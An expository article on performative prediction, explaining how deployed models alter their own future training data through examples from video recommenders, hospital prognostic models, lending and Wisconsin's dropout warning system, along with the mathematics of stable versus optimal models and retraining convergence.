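# Distribution shift caused by an AI system's own deployed actions

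## How a deployed system changes its own training data

Self-induced distribution shift is a change in an AI system's later training data caused by the system's own deployment. For example, a video site may use a model to predict how many minutes each visitor would spend on each video, then put the videos with the highest predictions at the top of the page. People mostly watch the videos they find there. The site logs this viewing, and its engineers retrain the model on the log. The log partly reflects the old model's predictions, because videos it rated highly were placed near the top and were watched for more minutes than they would have been further down.

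The software is a *model*, a function that makes a prediction from *features*, which are what the site knows about a visitor and a video. The model's adjustable numbers are its *parameters*, written θ. The *loss* measures how far the predictions are from what happened, such as the squared error in minutes, and *training* is the search for parameters that make the loss small. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action, here which videos go where on the page. The *data distribution* gives the frequency of every combination of features and outcome, and a log is a sample from it. *Retraining* means fitting a new model to the data collected while the last one was deployed, deploying the new model, and repeating the process.

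Large platforms train recommenders on data that earlier recommenders helped produce. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that YouTube uses to pick candidate videos for recommendation. The model is trained to predict which video a user clicked, given the user's history and current context, and half of the examples in an earlier training stage come from watch histories. Users can hardly click a video that the site never showed them, so these data depend heavily on what earlier recommenders selected. The live-streaming recommender in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) trains continuously on logs from the platform Kuaishou, using a 30-second sliding window. Engineers can't easily collect data free of this influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that an older YouTube policy, which chose among roughly a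 million videos and measured success by viewing time, could observe a reward only when the site showed a video to a real person.

Only part of the log results from the system's recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models users who sometimes follow a recommendation and sometimes choose for themselves among items they already know. The more often they choose for themselves, the less of the next training set should result from recommendations.

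### Telling it apart from other changes

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. School holidays alter what people watch, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of the population around a hospital growing older. This report calls such change *outside drift*. The literature also calls it exogenous shift, and calls the self-induced kind endogenous or performative. The difference is whether the data would have changed if nobody had deployed the system. Researchers cannot determine this from a log alone, but they can by using a comparison group that still gets the old version, provided the two groups do not affect each other. This condition is easy to break. In *Related Pins at Pinterest*, Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2017) describe a component that records which recommendations drew clicks and saves, and then promotes them. They warn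 that it could pick up a successful recommendation from an experimental group and promote it to the control group.

Self-induced shift differs from overfitting, in which a model has learned chance patterns in its training sample and does badly on new data from the same distribution. Engineers detect overfitting by holding back part of the log and testing the model on it. This test can't detect self-induced shift because the held-back data dates from before the new model went live, so a model can pass perfectly and still perform badly within a week of deployment.

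*Selective observation* is the related effect that causes the most confusion. The system determines which outcomes are recorded but doesn't change the outcomes themselves. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores never learns how the others would have repaid, so its records change with every new scoring model even if applicants behave the same. In the credit example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, the bank's prediction affects the outcome itself. The bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it rates them as risky, and the high rate makes default more likely.

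Imagining a complete record helps separate selective observation from the system's effect on outcomes. If the bank lent to a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, it would fill in missing repayment histories and reduce selective observation. This would not help borrowers already paying the high rate, although it would measure their difficulties more accurately. Liu and colleagues ran into both problems in one system. Their training data came to cover only pins (saved images) that the existing ranker already placed high, so they showed some random samples to collect the missing observations. The same pin also drew more clicks in an early position than in a late one. To account for this effect, their promotion component divided each pin's clicks by the number expected for the positions where it appeared.

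Self-induced shift can change who or what appears in the data (*covariate shift*) or how outcomes depend on features (*concept shift*). Fybish and Susnjak give hospital examples of both. A system that sorts incoming patients by urgency may alter which patients arrive and when, though the same symptoms still indicate the same illnesses. If a model predicts readmission and each high score triggers preventive care, patients with the same features return less often than they used to.

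Both can happen on the video site. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) notes that watch time depends on a video's length as well as on how well it suits the viewer. If producers notice that the ranking rewards watch time and start uploading longer videos, the stock of videos has changed. If a viewer watches the same video for longer because it now sits at the top, the link between features and outcome has changed. A model that was right about every kind of video stays right when the mix of videos changes, since it only encounters some kinds more often, but it becomes wrong when the link changes.

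### The distribution map and its sensitivity

Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general way to represent how deploying a model changes the data, in a paper first released in 2020 that founded the branch of learning theory known as *performative prediction*. Their *distribution map*, D(θ), assigns to each model θ the distribution of features and outcomes that appears after its deployment. In ordinary machine learning, D is constant, so the distribution is the same whichever model is deployed.

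The map D is fixed over time, so it excludes drift that the deployed model doesn't cause. It also ignores the effects of earlier deployments. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the world as reacting to each model "as if it were the first model deployed". This is a poor description of a viewer whose habits a recommender has shaped for a year. The operator also generally does not know the map, and each deployment directly reveals D only for the model now running.

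*Sensitivity*, ε, says how strongly the data can react. A map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. The left-hand side is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. Suppose that after an update 20 viewers in every 100 watch a video for ten minutes instead of five, and nothing else changes. A fifth of the distribution has moved by five minutes, so the Wasserstein distance is one minute. If the update moved the parameters by two units, the data moved half a minute per unit of parameter change. A measure that only counted how many records differ would give the same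 value whether those viewers watched for one extra second or one extra hour.

Comparing two deployed versions gives only a lower bound on ε, because ε has to cover every pair of models and another pair may shift the data more per unit of change in the parameters. The size of ε also depends on the parameters' units, so a value means little until it is compared with the properties of the loss.

### A running example

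The smallest case worth studying has one number for the model and one for the outcome:

y = a + bθ.

Here θ is the prediction, y is the resulting outcome, and a is the part of the outcome that the model does not influence. The *feedback coefficient* b is how much the outcome changes when the prediction rises by one. Random scatter around the line would not change what follows.

A prediction is self-fulfilling when b is positive and self-negating when b is negative. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives recommendations as an example of the first and traffic as an example of the second. Suppose that a is 2 minutes and b is 0.5 for a video. The site predicts that viewers will watch for 2 minutes and displays the video accordingly, and they watch for 3. The engineers raise the prediction to 3, the video moves up the page, and viewers now watch for 3.5,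 so the next correction is also upward. Now suppose that a is 90 cars a minute on some road and b is −0.5. A navigation service forecasts 90, drivers avoid the road, and only 45 turn up. The service lowers its forecast to 45, more drivers choose the road, and an average of 67.5 turn up, so the next correction reverses the last.

The sensitivity ε in this example is the absolute value of b, because a change of one in θ shifts every outcome by that amount. So ε measures how strong the feedback is, but not whether it confirms predictions or defeats them.

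Neither sign of feedback is good or bad in itself. Fybish and Susnjak contrast a mortality model, whose prediction may lead doctors to withdraw treatment and so cause the death, with a readmission model, whose warning prompts care that keeps the patient out of hospital, as the hospital wants. Anyone who scored the two models by comparing predictions with outcomes would rate the mortality model higher, even though the readmission model is the one that helps patients.

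### Morgenstern's objection and the replies of 1954

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, published a book on economic forecasting that objected to business forecasting as a whole. As Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*, Morgenstern argued that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". If the forecaster allows for those reactions and publishes a new forecast, people react to that one too. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other guesses, with no natural place to stop. He concluded that business forecasting as then practised was impossible in principle.

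In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a published forecast can be correct even though it changes the outcome. Simon considered voters who respond to a forecast by switching to the expected winner or to the expected loser.

A graph shows why a forecast can still come true when publishing it affects the outcome. Let p be a candidate's forecast share of the vote, between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the share the candidate actually gets once p is public. On a plot of R against p, forecast and outcome agree along the diagonal. The curve cannot lie below the diagonal at p = 0, because a vote share cannot be negative, or above it at p = 1, because a share cannot exceed 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some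 p. That forecast comes true after people have reacted to it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

A correct public forecast may not exist if people's response to forecasts is discontinuous. Suppose everyone goes to the beach when the forecast crowd is below half the town, and everyone stays home otherwise. No public forecast can be right, because a forecast below half brings the whole town and a forecast of half or more brings nobody. Findings in less contrived settings are mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct forecast. There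 can also be more than one correct forecast. If depositors run whenever they expect a run, a forecast of panic and a forecast of calm would both come true, so the forecaster in effect picks the outcome.

So Morgenstern's impossibility claim does not hold in general, but much of his practical worry remains. To compute the right forecast, one must know R. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. In the traffic example, the correct forecast is 60 cars a minute, since 90 − 0.5 × 60 = 60. Someone who knows a and b can solve for this number, but the navigation service does not have these values. It has only its last forecast and the traffic that followed.

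The service can correct its forecast and try again by retraining, but the 1954 theorem does not cover this. When the philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem as a claim about a series of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with the public, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. The existence of a correct forecast does not mean that successive corrections will reach it; they might circle it or move further away each time. The first question for any system that learns from its own effects is therefore whether its updates converge. The second is whether they can keep up with changing conditions. Drivers move house or a bridge closes, and a and b change while the service is still correcting for yesterday's conditions. The hope that continuous training removes the problem depends on the updates keeping up with such changes.

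## A stable model and the best model are different things

In the traffic example, a forecast of 60 cars a minute comes true after drivers react to it. If the service retrained on the resulting traffic, it would get 60 again, so the forecast is stable. It is also the best forecast, since no other would have a smaller error. The stable and best forecasts are the same here because the forecast affects only the average traffic, not the random scatter around it. If a prediction also affects how predictable the outcome is, the stable model may not have the lowest loss.

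Write L(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from the distribution D. A model θₛ is *stable* if, for every other model θ,

L(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ L(θ, D(θₛ)).

A model θₒ is *optimal* if, for every other model θ,

L(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ L(θ, D(θ)).

The first condition compares all models on the data that θₛ produced, while the second compares each model on the data it would produce itself. An optimal model therefore never has a higher loss than a stable one, since the second comparison includes the stable model. But an optimal model need not be stable, and if engineers deployed it and then retrained, they might get a different model.

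Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss in a way that explains the gap. Let φ be the model now running and θ a possible replacement. Then

L(θ, D(θ)) = L(θ, D(φ)) + [L(θ, D(θ)) − L(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the replacement's loss on existing data, and reducing it is ordinary *learning*. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the shift in the data once θ is deployed, and reducing it is *steering*. A video site can learn what its viewers like, or it can steer them towards videos whose viewing times are easier to predict. Retraining on logged data minimises only the first term, though some other training methods also reward steering.

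### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Each person has one feature x, which is +1 or −1, and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. The chance that y = 1 is 1/2 + (m + cθ)x, the model predicts 1/2 + θx, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The constant m is the feature's influence without any model, and c is the strength of the feedback. If y = 1 means that a borrower defaults, then with a positive c, a high predicted risk makes default more likely.

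To find the stable model, hold the data fixed at those produced by some deployed θ′. Under squared loss the best prediction is the true chance, so the best fit to these data is m + cθ′. Retraining returns the same model when θ = m + cθ, which gives

stable θ = m/(1 − c).

To find the optimal model, let the data move. The average loss is the squared gap between the prediction and the true chance, (m + cθ − θ)², plus the variance of the coin itself, 1/4 − (m + cθ)². These add up to

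1/4 − 2mθ + (1 − 2c)θ².

If c is below 1/2, this is smallest where its slope, −2m + 2(1 − 2c)θ, equals zero:

optimal θ = m/(1 − 2c).

With m = 0.1 and c = 0.25, the two models compare as follows.

| | θ | Predicted default, x = +1 | Actual default, x = +1 | Squared gap | Coin variance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70% | 65% | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.2300 |

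The optimal model's risk estimates are further from the actual default rates than the stable model's. It overstates the risk of the x = +1 group by five percentage points, which raises the group's actual default rate from 63.3% to 65%. Outcomes in the group become easier to predict because the rate is further from 50%. In the split above, going from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on existing data by 0.0044, while steering lowers the loss by 0.0067.

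Retraining would undo this gain. Engineers who had deployed the optimal model would see a 65% default rate where it predicted 70%, and would lower θ to 0.15. On the existing log, this correction would appear to reduce the loss from 0.2300 to 0.2275, but deploying the new model would raise the loss to 0.2313.

The gap between the two models widens as the feedback gets stronger. At c = 0.35, the optimal model predicts an 83% default rate for a group in which 72% then default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently well-behaved losses, stable and optimal models are close together when the model's predictions affect the data only weakly.

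Every number in the table would be the same if y = 1 meant repayment instead of default. The optimal model does better by making outcomes more lopsided, and whether that helps anyone depends on which outcome becomes more common, for whom, and how much it harms them.

### Why only one of them can be checked

An operator can test whether the current model is stable using data collected under that model. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it, the operator fits the best model to those data and checks whether it does better on them than the current model. If it doesn't, the current model is stable, apart from sampling error.

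The same log can't show whether the model is optimal. Suppose the bank has deployed θ = 0.133 and finds that 63.3% of the x = +1 group default. This result fits m = 0.1 and c = 0.25, in which case θ = 0.2 would have a lower loss. It also fits m = 0.133 and c = 0, in which case predictions have no effect and the bank already has the optimal model. Deploying a second value of θ would distinguish these cases, because the example has only two unknown constants. For a model with many parameters and an unfamiliar response, Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum requires exploring the entire distribution map. An operator who already knew the map well enough to simulate it could do this without experimenting on real people.

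Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A better model may exist, but the evidence for it would appear only after someone deployed a different model.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how this could happen in a hospital. Venovenous ECMO is a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors refuse it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts certain stem-cell transplant patients below that cutoff. Without the treatment, fewer of them may survive, which would seem to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, there will be no evidence of it in the hospital's records.

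Information can be lost even when a prediction doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. A patient who is predicted to die, and who would have died anyway, may die after doctors withdraw care. The prediction was right, but the record looks the same as it would if treatment could have saved the patient.

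### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a hospital would mistake this kind of harm for success. It measures accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome gets a higher score from the model than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper calls a deployed model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before.

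In their hypothetical motivating example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for those likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who would benefit.

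In an invented version of this case, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without. All patients used to receive it, so the first model predicts 70% and 50%. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Survival in the fast-growing group falls to 30%, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. One round of retraining lowers that group's prediction to 30%, so the same patients still go untreated and the model is stable.

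The model is also optimal, because no other pair of predictions has an average squared loss below its 0.21 under the 60% rule. To get the fast-growing group treated, a model would have to predict more than 60% survival for patients of whom 50% survive, which would raise the average loss to at least 0.235. Lowering the treatment threshold so that an accurate prediction of 50% was enough would still give a loss of 0.23, because outcomes are harder to predict at 50% survival than at 30%. The model is therefore both stable and optimal, even though it leads to 20 more deaths within six months per 100 patients in that group than if they were treated.

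Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their general results for a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, an old policy of treating either everyone or no one, and a new policy that treats only one of the two groups. Since care changes for only one group, the AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens. Whether a higher AUC is good depends on the old policy and the outcome being predicted. If everyone used to be treated and the hospital now treats only those with a good prognosis, a higher AUC means harm. If no one used to be treated and the hospital now gives high-risk patients a drug that prevents heart attacks, a successful drug lowers the AUC, because those patients become more like everyone else. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful policy and withdraw the useful one.

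In the numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Because the experiments use generated data, they show that the problem can arise without unusual conditions, but they don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals.

*Calibration* does not solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after deployment, then it has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. A stable model can still be useful, since it need not fit the old data. The stable radiotherapy model fits the new 30% survival rate but not the old 50%, and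 a model that had improved care could also fit its new data but not its old.

### Retraining on records the model has altered

These results concern a single deployment. Other researchers have simulated hospitals that keep retraining a model, and their findings depend on which of the model's predictions alter the records.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the effects of false alarms using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients died. In the simulation, if the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the clinician believes it, the patient gets palliative care and dies, so the next training set records a death. They set the alarm threshold so that the model initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, and tested each update on untouched records.

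When clinicians fully trusted a simple linear model, its false-alarm rate kept rising over 50 updates while its AUC stayed flat. Retraining raised the scores of many patients who would have survived but left the order of patients much the same, and the AUC depends only on order. In another test, which took the records year by year, a model trained only once, on the earliest data, outperformed one regularly retrained with this feedback. Without the feedback, the retrained model did better. Performance worsened more slowly when clinicians sometimes overrode the model.

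Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In the extreme case, where clinicians always follow the model, a model that predicts death for everyone will always be right. Its loss is zero, so it is both stable and optimal.

Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), points out that a model can seem to hold steady or improve on the records it has corrupted while its real performance declines. A *silent trial*, in which a hospital runs a model without showing its predictions to clinicians, cannot reveal the problem because the predictions don't affect anyone's treatment. When the initial false-alarm rate was 20%, larger neural networks got worse faster because they could fit the false deaths more closely. At 10%, size made no clear difference.

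In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated the opposite case, in which correct alarms save lives, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. When a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, clinicians sometimes intervene and the patient survives. The patient's record then shows a dangerous set of symptoms followed by a good outcome, and the next model trained on such records learns to underestimate the danger of those symptoms.

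The study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the retraining test in more detail. The researchers divided the Boston data into ten equal periods, trained a mortality model on one, simulated its use in the next, and retrained it. They required the model to catch 90% of deaths. Even when only 5% of correct alarms averted a death, a single retraining cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Performance then roughly levelled off. Saved patients do not account for the whole drop, because the simulation also changed the outcome of 1% of correctly cleared patients from survival to death, to represent neglect after the model had called them safe.

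An alarm that saves a patient looks like a false alarm in the record. Adam and colleagues (2022) note this but treat it as a separate problem from their own. Retraining on such records can be harmful because the new model may stop raising the alarms that kept patients alive. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case. The old score helped cause the outcomes, so a new score fitted to those outcomes becomes miscalibrated when it replaces the old one. As with the navigation service, the hospital's correction changes the reaction it was meant to account for.

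The contamination can also spread to a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to predict acute kidney injury and later trained a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. Using the first model averted 18 of these when 5% of its correct alarms were effective, and 185 when half were. In the published study, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, its ability to correctly identify patients who would survive.

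In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to set the rates in a retraining simulation. In the setting closest to the hospital's experience, 10% of alerts averted a bad outcome. They estimated that contamination would change the AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, although the changes would add up over time. This is much smaller than the drop Vaid and colleagues found at a 5% rate, so the larger drop may not be typical. The Toronto estimate is arguably more realistic because its rates come from a deployed system, but it covers only one hospital and the retraining was still simulated.

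Neither stability nor optimality measures welfare, because both are defined by a chosen loss, and under a loss that scores only predictions, a correctly predicted death is a success. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly, by giving a randomly chosen group of clinicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it.

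## When repeated retraining settles down

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends mainly on how strong the feedback is. In the running example, y = a + bθ, suppose a is 2 minutes and the first model predicts 0. Under squared loss, the best fit to a log is the average outcome, so each new prediction equals the outcome that the previous one produced. With b = 0.5, the predictions run 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and approach 4. With b = 1.5, they run 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 and keep growing.

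| b | Predictions after each retraining | Fixed point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | 4 | Converges from below |
| −0.5 | 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 | 1.33 | Converges from alternate sides |
| −1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | Cycles for ever |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | None | Grows by 2 each time |
| 1.5 | 2, 5, 9.5, 16.25 | −4 | Runs away |
| −1.5 | 2, −1, 3.5, −3.25 | 0.8 | Swings more and more widely |

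The fixed point is a/(1 − b), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by b. With b = 1.5 the fixed point is −4, since 2 + 1.5 × (−4) = −4. A deployed prediction of exactly −4 would stay at −4 after retraining, but −3.9 would become −3.85 and then move further away. Real outcomes have limits, so the predictions cannot grow forever. If the video lasts 10 minutes, they go 2, 5, 9.5, 10 and stay at 10, so a model that predicts 10 is stable.

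Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a version in which a and b differ between videos. A sufficiently flexible model fits each video separately, so its predictions can settle for some videos and run away for others. Hardt also shows that two retrainings are enough to calculate b. In the runaway case, the prediction rises by 3 and then by 4.5, so b is 4.5/3 = 1.5. The engineers could then calculate the fixed point without reaching it by retraining. This works only if the response is linear and stays the same between rounds, and if there is enough data to make sampling error negligible.

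### The contraction theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a convergence condition that also covers models with many parameters. It combines the sensitivity ε with two properties of the loss.

The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola whose slope changes by γ per unit. It then has a single minimum, and its slope at a distance r from that minimum is at least γr. The loss is *β-smooth in the data* if moving a record by one unit changes this slope by at most β. A small change in the data can therefore move the best fit further when β is larger or γ is smaller.

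The *contraction factor* is ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model θₛ, and after t rounds of retraining

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ ρᵗ · ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

In the running example, the slope of the squared loss is 2(θ − y). It changes by 2 per unit of either θ or y, so γ and β are both 2 and ρ is the absolute value of b. Convergence is fast unless ρ is close to 1. Retraining removes 99% of the initial distance within 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 44 at ρ = 0.9 and 459 at ρ = 0.99.

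Unlike ε, ρ does not depend on the units of the parameters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that rescaling therefore cannot bring ρ below the threshold. For instance, if the site's engineers wrote the prediction in half-minutes, ε would halve, but β would also halve and γ would fall to a quarter of its value, so ρ would not change.

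Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short form of the proof, which compares two deployed models, θ and φ. Retraining fits the model G(θ) to D(θ) and the model G(φ) to D(φ). The proof puts a lower and an upper bound on the slope of the average loss on D(θ) at G(φ).

The lower bound comes from strong convexity. This loss has its minimum at G(θ), so its slope at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between G(θ) and G(φ).

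The upper bound comes from the data. On D(φ) the slope at G(φ) would be zero, because G(φ) is the best fit there. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, a similar inequality replaces the zero.) Any slope on D(θ) must therefore come from the difference between the two distributions. By the definition of sensitivity, the earth mover's distance between them is at most ε‖θ − φ‖, and each unit of movement changes the slope by at most β. Together the bounds give

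γ · ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ · ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. If φ is stable, then G(φ) = φ, so each round shrinks the current model's distance from φ to at most ρ times its previous value. The inequality also implies that a stable model exists. Setting φ = G(θ) shows that each update is at most ρ times as large as the one before. The updates therefore add up to a finite distance, and the models approach a limit.

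The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because ε measures how strongly the data respond when the model changes in the worst direction. Suppose a site predicts viewing times for a trailer and for the film it advertises. Each extra minute predicted for the trailer improves its placement and adds 1.5 minutes to the film's viewing time, and predictions have no other effect on viewing times. Then ρ is 1.5, but retraining still settles after two rounds. The first round corrects the prediction for the trailer, whose viewing time doesn't depend on predictions, and the second corrects the prediction for the film.

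### Learning from one record at a time

The theorem assumes that each refit uses the whole distribution, but an operator has only a finite log of records. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that with finite data, retraining still gets close to the stable model and stays nearby, under a stricter limit on ε. However, the number of records their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of quantities in each record.

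Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this requirement by analysing *stochastic gradient descent*, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each record to reduce the loss on that record. They proved that if ρ is below 1, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps, even when the operator deploys every adjustment immediately. Halving the distance therefore takes about four times as many steps. This is slower than the geometric rate for full refits because single records are noisy, but it is the same order as for learning without feedback. In their experiments, immediate deployment generally did better when feedback was weak, and collecting several records between deployments did better when it was strong.

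Taking smaller steps does not remove the threshold. With b = 1.5, the outcome exceeds any positive prediction, so a step of any size raises the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that for any ρ of 1 or more, there are cases in which gradient descent fails for every choice of step sizes.

### When the loss is too flat or the response jumps

Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can prevent convergence. In a counterexample from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the loss is yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, then y is 0.001 and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1, and retraining alternates between the two ends. A stable model exists at 0, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

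If the response is discontinuous, there may be no stable model, as in the beach example. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is squared error, and every outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the 0s gives θ = 0, which produces 1s, and retraining on those gives θ = 1, which produces 0s again. The sensitivity is infinite because two models on either side of 1/2 can be arbitrarily close while their outcomes still differ by 1.

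Each refit in this example has zero loss on the existing log but the maximum possible loss, 1, after deployment, so retraining alternates between the two worst models. The optimal model, θ = 1/2, has a loss of 1/4. If the jump went in the opposite direction, with outcomes of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, θ = 0 and θ = 1 would both be stable. The radiotherapy model similarly settled despite its 60% treatment threshold, because withholding treatment made a low prediction come true.

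### The cutoff in Wisconsin's schools

Institutions often act on predictions by comparing them with a cutoff. Wisconsin's education department did this from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Its Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and the department trained new models every year. A student was labeled high-risk if the estimate plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785. The department advised schools to prioritize high-risk students, so an effective label would help prevent the outcome it predicted.

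Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, looked for a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff. Students just above and just below it should be alike except for their labels, so a jump would be an effect of the label. The researchers estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval was −2 to 11.6, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For a moderate label instead of a low one, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.1.

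Farina and Perdomo cite this study as empirical evidence of a discontinuous jump, but these intervals don't support a claim that strong. The version published in 2025 still concludes that the system may have had no positive effect. The effect may be weak because the state never prescribed what schools should do for the students they were warned about.

If the jump is real, it could produce the same alternation for some students. Suppose that in a group with identical features, 73% would graduate with a moderate label and 78% with a high-risk one. A model that predicts 73% puts them below the cutoff, which is about 75.5% with the margin included, so they get the high-risk label and 78% graduate. The retrained model then predicts 78%, so they lose the label and the rate returns to 73%. No accurate prediction exists for this group. In practice the cycle would be slow and blurred, because each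 year's model learned from five cohorts whose graduation results were already known.

Each student's outcome can jump at a cutoff while outcomes across the whole population change gradually. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows this for a bank that lends above a cutoff score. Moving the cutoff slightly affects only the applicants in between, so the strength of the feedback is at most the effect of a loan on repayment times the density of applicants near the cutoff. In Wisconsin, only about 1% of students were within 0.01 of the high-risk cutoff, so an update that shifted every score by one percentage point would change about half a percent of the labels. Even if a label adds five percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, the update would change whether only two or three students in 10,000 graduate. This rough estimate suggests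 that the feedback was far too weak to destabilise the model as a whole, although the cutoff could unsettle the predictions for a narrow band of students.

### Finding a stable model when feedback is strong

If the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the parameters have a limited range, a stable model exists however strong the feedback is, but retraining may fail to reach it when ρ is 1 or more. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a stable model is *PPAD-complete* just above ρ = 1, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

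PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. The standard example is a network of one-way paths, where each junction has at most one way in and one way out. The solver knows a junction where one path starts. Since the network is finite and paths cannot merge, that path must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. A short program can describe a network with more junctions than any computer could visit, so following the path may take far too long. The class also includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for one.

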